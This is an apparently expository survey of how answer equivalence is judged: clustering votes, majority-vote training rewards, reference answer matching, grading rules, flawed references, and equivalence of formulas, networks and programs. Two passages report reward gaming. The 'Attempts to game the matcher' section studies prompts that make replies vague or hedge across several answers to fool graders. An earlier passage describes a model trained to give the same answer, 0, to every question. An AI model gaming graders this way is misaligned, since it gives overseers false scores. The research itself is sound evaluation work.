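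Two methods from 2026 instead group embeddings. Both use agglomerative clustering, which starts with every sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average cosine distance between them. They differ in when they stop merging and in which member of the largest group they return.

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, call their version embedding-based agreement. It groups the samples and returns the one closest to the centre of the largest group. It picks the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which compares each sample's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. This score is undefined for a single group, so the method divides the samples even when they all agree. The table compares a random sample with the method's choice from 256 samples.

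| Task | Model | Random sample | Embedding-based agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions, % correct | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 70.1 |
| Python functions, % correct | Qwen3 8B | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| Maths problems, % correct | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 63.9 |
| Maths problems, % correct | Qwen3 8B | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| News summaries, word overlap with a reference | Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| News summaries, word overlap with a reference | Qwen3 8B | 27.8 | 28.2 |

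The gain on summaries is small and disappears for the larger Qwen 32B. With four samples from Qwen, universal self-consistency did better on maths problems (88.3% compared with 86.7%), but with 16 or more, the responses no longer fitted into the prompt.

Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried returning the sample nearest the centre of all samples, without clustering them first. They conclude that clustering adds little. Their figures support this for Llama's maths answers, where both methods reach 63.9%. But for Qwen, the method without clustering reaches only 85.3%, so most of the gain over a random sample depends on clustering.

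Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested a similar method, semantic cluster voting, on three models with two to three billion parameters. The method merges samples into groups and stops before the largest jump in distance between one merge and the next. If five samples would merge at distances of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.50, it stops before the last merge and leaves two groups. For text, it returns the member of the largest group that is most similar to the others. For maths, it groups the extracted answers and returns the most frequent value in the largest group.

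The 250 test prompts were 120 open-ended requests, 80 questions that need an answer in prose and 50 maths problems. In a larger run with 200 maths problems, using 32 samples raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended requests, an LLM judge scored the responses from 1 to 10, and the best average gain for any of the three models was 0.30 points. On the prose questions, Qwen's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

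Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the weak results on open text to a lack of variety in the samples. For half of the open-ended prompts, the largest group contained at least 97% of Qwen's samples. All 64 responses to "Should I buy a horse?" opened with the same framing and differed only in the factors they listed. Raising the temperature to 1.5 produced more variety but worse responses, and the responses that won the vote scored 0.64 points lower than a single response at the normal temperature.

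The embeddings may exaggerate how similar the responses are. Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that their measure groups together responses that share a template but differ in substance. Hoche and colleagues found the same weakness in a sentence encoder. Ahmed and Elafifi got similar results with two other encoders, but those could share the weakness. Universal self-consistency gives their explanation better support, because it uses no embeddings and still gained at most 0.33 points on Qwen's open-ended responses.

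They attribute the uniformity to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The median share of the largest group was 0.38 before this training and 0.97 after it. They report using eight samples per prompt for both figures, but eight samples can't produce a share of 0.97, so the comparison probably mixes sample sizes. On another set of 40 prompts, the increase was smaller, from 0.75 to 1.00.

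When responses vary, the largest group isn't always the best choice. If people reasonably disagree about a question, a vote returns the most common view without showing the user that there were others.

### Comparing answers instead of reasoning

For maths, Ahmed and Elafifi compare final answers because two correct solutions reach the same result but may take different steps. Ontalvilla and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by comparing whole solutions. The table shows the percentage of maths problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved under three voting rules.

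| What the vote compares | 4 samples | 16 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole solutions | 57.6 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Embeddings of final answers | 60.1 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| Final answers, exact match | 58.2 | 67.3 | 71.9 |

Removing the reasoning before comparing outputs adds 5.3 points with 256 samples. Embeddings of whole solutions also reflect differences in wording and the order of steps, which can separate solutions that reach the same answer. With many samples, exact matching works even better, perhaps because embeddings place different numbers too close together.

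However, a vote on final answers gives sound and unsound reasoning equal weight. A solution to the train problem might count 30 minutes until 15:00 and 60 minutes after it. Both numbers are wrong, but they add up to 90, so the solution counts as a vote for the correct answer. If the system returns this solution in full, the user also gets its faulty explanation.

The problem is worse when the user needs the reasoning. All attempted proofs of a theorem end with the same statement, so a vote on conclusions would group valid proofs with invalid ones. Comparing the full texts would separate valid proofs that take different routes. Voting on proofs would need a rule for deciding when two arguments are the same, and even then the most common argument could be invalid.

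### Majority agreement as a training reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. For maths problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer matches a reference. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference with the majority answer. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and a program extracts the answers and counts identical ones. Responses with the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 12.9% of the questions from AIME 2024, a maths competition, before training on those same questions without their answers, and 40.2% afterwards.

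This worked even though the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. The wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and correctly got a reward of 0. As a result, 92% of the rewards were correct.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, extended the idea to free-form answers. Each response gets a reward equal to the share of samples in its semantic cluster. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the method groups maths answers with text patterns and free-form answers with an entailment model. The training algorithm then compares each reward $r_i$ with the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ of the rewards for the same question:

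$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With correct grouping of the first ten train answers, the six right ones get a reward of 0.6 and the four wrong ones 0.4, so $A_i$ is +0.82 for the right answers and −1.22 for the wrong ones. A rule that is too strict splits the right answers into three pairs, and each right answer gets a reward of only 0.2. $A_i$ is then −0.82 for the right answers and +1.22 for "130 minutes", so training reinforces the error. Even if all ten answers are right, a strict rule rewards the most common wording and penalises the rest, so the model learns a format instead of better reasoning.

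A rule that is too loose can reward several wrong answers together, as in the vote that merged "130 minutes" with "1.30 hours". If it merges all the answers, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the question. A rule that accepts entailment in one direction could also favour vague answers. "More than an hour" follows from both "90 minutes" and "130 minutes", so it can join either group and receive that group's reward.

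Whether such errors spoil training depends on whether they push updates in the same direction across questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared updates based on majority answers with updates based on correct answers. For five models, the two pointed in nearly the same direction when averaged over many questions, because the errors differed from question to question and largely cancelled out. Reversing 30% of the correct rewards at random shortens the expected update to 40% of its length but doesn't change its direction. When the same share was reversed by a fixed rule, which rejected the longest correct responses and accepted the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost its original direction.

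A flawed equivalence rule could have a similar effect, since it applies to every question. The entailment model that Hoche and colleagues tested, for example, tended to separate short correct answers from long ones. If such a model supplied the rewards, it could penalise unusually long answers throughout training. Zhang and colleagues' method still raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%, but MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, so it wouldn't show whether the model's free-form answers had become shorter or more uniform.

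Even a perfect equivalence rule can't prevent a model from learning to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that had learned to do this after 846 training steps on science questions. In one response, its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but its final answer was 0. All the other samples also ended in 0, so the response received the full reward. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by skipping questions whose semantic entropy is very low. They also skip those with very high entropy, because they consider the answers unreliable. Grouping errors affect this filter too. The strict rule raises the entropy of the train answers from 0.67 to 1.33, so an upper limit of 1 would exclude a question that most samples answered correctly.

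## Matching a model's answer to a reference answer

A test with reference answers doesn't need a vote to decide which answer is right, but a grader still has to compare each free-form reply with its reference. Chandak and colleagues describe the underlying problem in terms of sets. If $R$ is the reply to a question $Q$, and $\mathcal{A}_Q$ is the set of all correct answers to $Q$, the grader has to decide whether

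$$R \in \mathcal{A}_Q$$

If only one string is correct, comparing characters is enough. But most questions have too many correct wordings to list, and the grader usually has just one of them, the reference answer $a$.

### Choosing, judging and matching

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by showing the model a correct answer alongside several wrong ones, so the grader only has to check which one it picked. But the model no longer has to produce an answer, and it can sometimes find the right option without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On new questions from MMLU-Pro, which mostly have ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of TruthfulQA with two options, it scored 83%. In one biology question, the correct option was much longer than the others, and in a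 chemistry question it was the only one without a unit.

An LLM judge without a reference answer sees only the question and the reply, and has to work out whether the reply is correct, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question. In answer matching, the model also sees the reference answer and only has to decide whether the reply agrees with it, given the question. This often means recognising a paraphrase or converting a unit. Chandak and colleagues write the relation as an equivalence, $R \equiv a$, but the rule in their prompt applies in only one direction. An entailment model could test the same relation.

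Checking a reply directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference answer. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a program can quickly check a reply for loops. Comparing the reply with a reference network is harder, because the same network can be drawn and labelled in many ways. The comparison would also reject most correct replies, since countless different networks contain a loop. A reply that matches a correct reference is correct, but one that doesn't match can be ruled wrong only if all correct answers to the question are equivalent.

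### Agreement with human graders

Chandak and colleagues first compared grading methods on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The answers are numbers or formulas, so a rule-based program could supply the correct verdicts. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program when grading answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Grading method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
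| Answer matching, DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| LLM judge without a reference, DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice, all options together | 0.26 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters that had the reference answer graded far better than a model about 400 times its size that didn't. In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice and the program disagreed, the model being tested had got the question right as multiple choice but wrong in free form.

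The one-at-a-time version requires the model to accept the right option and reject every wrong one. This version estimated the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, yet its π was only 0.43. It gave credit for roughly the right number of questions, but often for the wrong ones. An accurate average score is therefore weak evidence that a grader's individual verdicts are correct.

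No program can check answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded replies from four models by hand. They graded 800 replies to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Recent matchers, including the small Qwen3-4B, agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference agreed less with the humans, and over 80% of the strongest judge's errors were replies that it accepted and the humans rejected.

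The human graders also relied on the reference answers, because they couldn't be experts in every subject. The study therefore shows that language models can match answers to references about as well as people can, but not how often the references are right.

The researchers also had to discard many questions. Some, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", make no sense without their options, and others have several correct answers. A language model first reduced the 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions to 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. The researchers sampled 800 of these and kept 493 that both graders judged to be specific enough and to have a single correct answer. They kept 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. The high agreement applies to these selected questions, which include relatively few from law, psychology and history.

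On the questions that remained, switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the ranking of models. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond, while several GPT models rose. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20%, and the best models reached about 60%. Using a different matcher had little effect on the ranking. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer replies when they could see the options, often solving the problem first and then going through the options one by one.

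### Replies that agree only in part

A reply can agree with the reference only partly, and the grader then needs a rule. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed rules for grading answers to 1,000 short factual questions, selected and corrected from an earlier OpenAI benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also gives detailed rules, for 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Both benchmarks use a language model as the matcher and have a separate grade, "not attempted", for replies that don't give an answer. *AA-Omniscience* also has a grade for partly correct replies. The table compares the two sets of rules with the prompt Chandak and colleagues used.

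| Reply | Chandak and colleagues | Haas and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds detail to the reference | match | correct unless it contradicts the reference | correct in one example, partly correct in another |
| Omits a detail that the question didn't ask for | no match | correct | correct |
| Gives a slightly different number | match if within 1% | correct if within a range stored with the question | correct if it agrees to the last significant figure |
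| Lists several candidates without choosing | no explicit rule | not attempted | not attempted |

**More specific than the reference.** If the reference for the BSkyB question is "1998", the one-sided rule accepts the wrong date "3 May 1998", because the reference gives only the year. Haas and colleagues tell the matcher to consider only the part of the reply that answers the question and to ignore anything else that doesn't contradict the reference. That is reasonable if the question asks for the year, but the score is no evidence that the extra details are true.

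*SanSi* (2026) makes a finer distinction. Its grader accepts a reply with "further words that only add detail" but labels a narrower answer as partial, which doesn't count as right. If the reference is "dog", the reply "Labrador" could fit either description. *SanSi* tested the grader on 9,144 replies identical to a reference and 499 replies moved to a different question. The grader accepted all the identical replies and rejected all the moved ones, but neither test includes the borderline cases that the labels are meant for.

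When a reply is less specific than the reference, the rule has to take the required level of detail from the question. For example, "1998" may or may not be enough for a reference of "1 October 1998", depending on what the question asks for. Both benchmarks accept "San Francisco" when the question asks for a city and the reference is "San Francisco, California". The prompt by Chandak and colleagues requires a reply to cover everything in the reference, so a matcher that applied it literally would reject this reply. Such strictness could also make a model seem inconsistent in a rewording test when it has only left out a detail. Haas and colleagues corrected some references whose dates were more or less precise than the question required.

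**Rounded numbers.** A single tolerance doesn't suit every quantity. Under a literal reading of the 1% rule, 1985 matches 1998, because the two differ by only 0.65% of their average. Haas and colleagues instead store an acceptable range with each numeric answer. They generally require an exact match for counts up to 50, and allow about 1% for quantities up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's main score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. Some ranges are still odd, such as one spanning more than 200,000 people for a question about the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018.

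Jackson and colleagues' rule about the last significant figure conflicts with some of their own examples. They count "100.2 million" as correct for a reference of "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct for a reference of 28 million, because it gives more detail than required. They also accept "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. The rule has a useful exception for identifiers. If the reference is software version 1.5.0, the reply "1.5" is incorrect, though the two would be equal as numbers.

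Financial figures need their own matching rules. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a grader that keeps plus and minus signs, converts units where the context supports it and, unless the question specifies a precision, accepts more decimal places than the reference has.

A hedged reply such as "I think it was 1998, but I'm not sure" still gives an answer, and Haas and colleagues grade it as correct or incorrect based on that answer. When the answer is a number, though, slight hedging can count as not answering. If the acceptable range is 118,000 to 122,000, their rules count "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted.

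**Several answers at once.** "It was either 1998 or 1999" contains the reference but leaves the choice to the reader. A rule that only looks for the reference would reward a model for listing guesses. Haas and colleagues therefore require a reply to settle on one candidate, and otherwise count it as not attempted. How much this matters depends on the scoring formula. Their main score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct replies among all questions, and correct replies among attempted questions. Jackson and colleagues subtract the number of incorrect replies from the number of correct ones and divide by the number of questions:

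$$\mathrm{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

Here $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted replies. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly. For each of the other 20, it lists two candidate answers, one of which is correct. The table shows how counting these 20 replies differently changes both scores.

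| Grade for the 20 replies | Haas and colleagues' score | Jackson and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 50.0 | 0 |
| Not attempted | 55.6 | 20 |
| Correct | 70.0 | 40 |

A reply can give the right answer and then contradict it, as in "It launched in 1998. The launch took place in 1999." Haas and colleagues count a reply as incorrect if it contains a factual statement that contradicts the reference. But they count a reply as correct if it considers 1999 and then settles on 1998, so the matcher has to identify the reply's final position.

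### Attempts to game the matcher

A model that benefits from a high score might learn to write replies that exploit such rules. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested three simple ways of doing this. They had two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond under four prompts:

- The baseline prompt asks for a concise answer of three or four sentences.
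- The verbose prompt asks for 10 to 15 sentences.
- The strategic prompt tells the model to be vague and to consider including several answers if it is unsure.
- The forward prompt also shows the model the options. It tells the model to put the most correct one near the beginning and the most incorrect one near the end, and to present both as valid.

Four matchers (GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B) then compared the replies with the reference answers twice, once giving a yes-or-no verdict and once giving a score from 0 to 1. The manipulated replies generally scored lower than the baseline replies.

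Khatore and colleagues also measured how often manipulation helped on individual questions. With yes-or-no verdicts, the strategic prompt turned a rejected reply into an accepted one for at most 9.4% of GPQA-Diamond questions in any combination of model, matcher and question type. With graded scores, it raised the score for 13% to 49% of them. They conclude that yes-or-no verdicts are harder to game. However, the two measures aren't equivalent, because a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts as a success under graded scoring, but a yes-or-no matcher would probably reject both replies.

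The strategic prompt's average effect also depended on which model wrote the replies. With graded scores, the prompt lowered GPT-4.1 mini's average on GPQA-Diamond for every matcher and question type. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average in seven of eight comparisons, by at most 0.23 standard deviations. Khatore and colleagues name Gemma-2-2B on GPQA-Diamond as the only exception to the general decline, but their detailed results include these small increases for the other matchers too.

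Gemma-2-2B was an outlier for a different reason. With yes-or-no verdicts, it gave much higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA-Diamond, and for some groups of questions it accepted every reply. A matcher this lenient can appear resistant to manipulation, because if it accepts every baseline reply, there are no rejected replies to manipulate and the success rate is zero. Chandak and colleagues found that small Qwen models were good matchers, but this result shows that small models in general may not be.

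Manipulated replies may score lower because they contain fewer correct answers, rather than because the matchers detected the manipulation. Under the strategic prompt, the model is told that it doesn't need to be accurate. For a question about the spectrum of ionised lithium, the baseline reply gives the wavelengths as one-ninth of hydrogen's. The strategic reply gives only a vague description, that they are shorter by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. A matcher would be right to reject the strategic reply for its vagueness alone. A better test would add a wrong answer to replies known to be correct and leave everything else unchanged.

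Questions that don't suit free-form answers add some noise. Khatore and colleagues removed questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", but their GPQA-Diamond set still has all 198 questions. Chandak and colleagues had considered only 126 of them suitable.

The most important limitation is that the attacks didn't adapt. Each prompt was the same for every question, and no one searched for wordings that a particular matcher would accept. Khatore and colleagues recommend testing attacks that do search for them, and cite earlier research in which superficial features of a text swayed LLM judges. A model trained with a matcher's verdicts as rewards could in effect search for such wordings.

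### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

If the reference is wrong, even a perfect matcher rejects correct answers and accepts any that repeat the error. If the reference is correct but incomplete, such as one name where several would do, the matcher still rejects some correct answers but doesn't accept wrong ones. In a sample of 624 answers, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that grading against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. The researchers suggest consulting independent facts when the references aren't enough to decide.

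A matcher could also use its own knowledge to overrule a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats this as a failure, because the task is to compare the reply with the reference provided. In a check of 30 verdicts, *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found one such case. The question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was meant to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The model replied that the boy and the girl have no names, and the judge accepted this although it didn't match the reference. The reply was a sensible answer to an unclear question. But if matchers overrule references, scores depend on what each matcher knows, and the advantage over judging without a reference shrinks.

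Errors in references matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's references are wrong, a model is equally likely to be right on every question, and its wrong answers never match a wrong reference. If the model answers 60% of the questions correctly, the matcher rejects 43% of its answers, and about 7% of those are correct. If the model answers 98% correctly, the matcher rejects 6.9% of its answers, and 71% of those are correct. Even a perfect model would score only 95%.

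Physics benchmarks appear to have reached this stage. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review the 250 questions, from four of the benchmarks, on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. The physicists attributed 143 cases to a faulty question or reference, 95 to the grader and only 12 to the model. Most of the grader's errors came from two benchmarks that use rule-based programs. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the grader is a language model, the physicists attributed 86 of 98 cases to the question or reference and only 4 to the grader.

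GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the 86 faulty questions were removed, leaving 116 of 202. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of questions. If the model had scored nothing on the removed questions, removing them would have raised its score to 82.3% without regrading the rest. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the model had answered the removed questions correctly, though Ansari and colleagues report that it often had.

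Some questions are too ambiguous to have a single correct reference answer. One question, about the energy of a magnetic system, didn't specify which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A physicist fixed the question by adding the missing formula. Accepting either value would also have worked, but widening the numerical tolerance to cover both would have accepted many wrong answers between them.

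*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in theoretical physics. The researchers asked for numbers instead of formulas where they could, because a formula can take many equivalent forms and a language model comparing them could introduce errors. They initially concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made mistakes on several problems. When the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer. The model's final score was 49 out of 50 with web access. Two other problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the researchers extended the reference answers to accept the conventions the models had chosen.

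Rechecking only the replies that a grader rejected can raise a score but never lower it, and it can't reveal cases where the model and the reference make the same error. Two people are unlikely to independently reach the same wrong number in a long calculation, but some of Chandra and colleagues' experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their errors may not be independent of the model's. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* describes a review of a financial benchmark that also found wrongly accepted answers. The researchers checked answers against the original company reports and excluded 377 questions whose correct answer they couldn't determine, which left 8,495.

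## Formulas, programs and formal theorem statements

Prose has no fixed rule for when two texts say the same thing, so graders disagree about how much detail a reply needs. Networks, formulas and programs have exact definitions of sameness, but a computer can't always apply such a definition quickly, or at all, and the definition may not suit the task.

### Networks

Two networks are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a reference network has the links 1–2, 2–3, 3–1 and 3–4, and a reply has the links A–B, B–C, C–D and D–B. Renaming 1 as C, 2 as D, 3 as B and 4 as A turns the first into the second, so they are isomorphic. Trying every renaming always gives the right verdict, but the number of renamings grows quickly, from 24 for four points to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20.

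No one has proved that this problem, graph isomorphism, is NP-hard, though Chandak and colleagues write that it is "known to be NP-Hard". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) states that graph isomorphism is in NP, but that no one knows whether it is among the hardest problems there or whether an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. If it were NP-hard, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse to its second level, which most specialists consider unlikely. A related problem, whether one network contains a copy of another, is known to be NP-hard.

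The best known bound improved in November 2026. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026), in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions*, reduced the worst-case running time for networks with $n$ points from

$$\exp\big(O((\log n)^3)\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \exp\big(O((\log n)^2)\big) = n^{O(\log n)}$$

The exponent here grows slowly with $n$, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm would need a fixed exponent. If no point has more than $d$ links, the bound is $n^{O(\log d)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed $d$. In practice, existing programs compare most networks quickly.

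The error doesn't undermine Chandak and colleagues' argument that checking a reply for a loop is easier than matching it to a reference network.

### Mathematical answers

In Chandak and colleagues' experiment on competition maths, the correct verdicts came from Math-Verify, a free program by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. According to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify*, an entry in a software catalogue, the program works in three steps:

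1. It searches the reply for the answer, using text patterns in a set order of priority.
2. It converts the answer into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.
3. It compares this object with the one for the reference answer.

In an example from the documentation for Hugging Face's program *Math-Verify*, the reference is $\{1,3\} \cup \{2,4\}$ and the reply is $\{1,2,3,4\}$. The strings differ, but the union equals the set in the reply, so the answers match. For formulas with variables, a common test is to subtract one from the other and simplify. The difference between $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ simplifies to 0, so they are equal. According to the documentation, the order of the two inputs matters, so Math-Verify is better suited to grading replies against a reference than to grouping replies by meaning.

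A grading program can go wrong before it compares any answers. In July 2024, the user invalid-access pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM Leaderboard 2?* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had scored only 2.72 on the hardest competition problems. Another user, SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, quoted a report that right answers from a Qwen model had counted as invalid. The leaderboard's staff replied that the Llama and Qwen models had not followed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. If a program looks for an answer after a fixed phrase and the model puts it in a box instead, the program may find nothing to compare. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face later regraded all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard.

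Hugging Face supports its claim that Math-Verify is more accurate by listing a score of 0.1328 with Math-Verify, compared with 0.0802 and 0.1288 with two other checkers. A checker could raise the score by recognizing more correct answers or by accepting more wrong ones, and the scores alone don't show why Math-Verify's is higher.

Two formulas can be equal without both answering the question. If the task is to factorise $x^2-1$, the reference answer is $(x-1)(x+1)$. A reply that repeats $x^2-1$ is equal to the reference but isn't factorised, and a checker that only tests equality would accept it. Equality can also depend on an unstated assumption. For example, $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ only if $x$ is not negative.

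Even with the assumptions settled, no program can decide every case. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that this is impossible for a class of formulas that combine a variable $x$, rational numbers, $\pi$ and $\ln 2$ using addition, subtraction, multiplication, the sine and exponential functions, and absolute values. No algorithm can decide for every formula $f$ in this class whether

$$f(x) = 0 \quad \text{for all real } x$$

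Since $a = b$ means that $a - b = 0$, no algorithm can decide equality for all of these formulas either. The proof uses the fact that $\sin(\pi x)$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number. This lets formulas encode whether an equation has whole-number solutions, which no algorithm can decide for every equation.

Despite Richardson's theorem, a checker can reliably compare simpler answers. It can always determine whether two polynomials with rational coefficients are equal by expanding both and comparing the coefficients. For harder formulas, it may have to give up or compare approximate values, and comparing approximate values can cause false merges. For example, $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than 10⁻¹². Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, which is too few to distinguish the two numbers.

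### Programs

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every valid input. No procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. Suppose program Z ignores its input and prints 0, while program Q runs some program P, discards anything P prints, and then prints 0. Q is equivalent to Z exactly when P eventually stops, because Q never prints anything if P runs forever. Deciding whether Q and Z are equivalent would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953 with Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do.

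Running both programs on the same inputs can prove that they differ, since one different output is enough. It can prove that they are equivalent only if the tests cover every input, which is rarely practical. Two 32-bit integers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and testing a billion per second would take about 585 years. If two programs differ on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ random tests all miss the difference is

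$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

When a difference affects one input in a thousand, 1,000 random tests miss it 37% of the time and 3,000 miss it 5% of the time. Rare cases, such as empty lists, may need their own tests.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes an AI system that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The converted code passed zlib's tests, and the system then proved it correct for every possible input. The proof is about the Lean version, so it doesn't by itself show that the original C program behaves the same way.

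Sun, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, tested whether language models can judge equivalence by reading code. They built a dataset called PolyHuman from human-written C++, Java and Python solutions to 5,035 programming-contest problems. For each problem and language, they sampled two solutions that passed all the contest's tests and one that failed. They labelled a pair equivalent if both solutions passed and not equivalent if only one did. Nine models then judged 500 pairs of each of 15 types. The table shows the average percentage of correct verdicts for five of the models.

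| Model | Equivalent, same language | Equivalent, different languages | Not equivalent, same language | Not equivalent, different languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 82.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3 | 63.0 | 92.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 55.3 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 59.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 38.0 | 33.3 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Mistral-7B called nearly every pair equivalent, so on an older benchmark with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs it scored 51%, about the same as random guessing. GPT-o4-mini, the best of the nine, did no worse comparing programs across languages than within one. Its accuracy depended more on how the programs were produced. It was right for 97% of pairs of short programs that differed by automatic edits, but only 82% of pairs of independently written programs in another benchmark. The open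 models had at most 20 billion parameters and GPT-o4-mini dates from 2025, so the scores don't indicate how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Harder problems increased both kinds of error. From the easiest level to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs that GPT-o4-mini recognised fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly called equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33.3%. Even after controlling for difficulty, length, language and the correct label, it was somewhat more likely to call two programs equivalent if their code looked alike, a weakness similar to one found in embeddings of prose.

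To study the errors, Sun and colleagues ran GPT-o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs. Its verdicts varied between runs for 162 of them. It contradicted the label in at least two of the three runs for 81 pairs, of which 46 were apparent false merges and 35 apparent false splits. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected nine, and the researchers examined the other 72 by hand:

| Cause of the disagreement | Pairs |
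|---|---|
| Missed a detail of how the code runs | 21 |
| Judged by the general approach without comparing behaviour | 11 |
| Misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
| Misinterpreted a property that determines the behaviour | 6 |
| Lacked mathematical or other subject knowledge | 5 |
| Misunderstood what equivalence means | 1 |
| The model was right and the label was wrong | 17 |

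In one case, the model missed a detail and treated two different programs as equivalent. Both collected the prime factors of numbers, but only one divided out each factor after finding it. In another case, the model overlooked that a built-in search function may return any matching position when a list contains duplicates.

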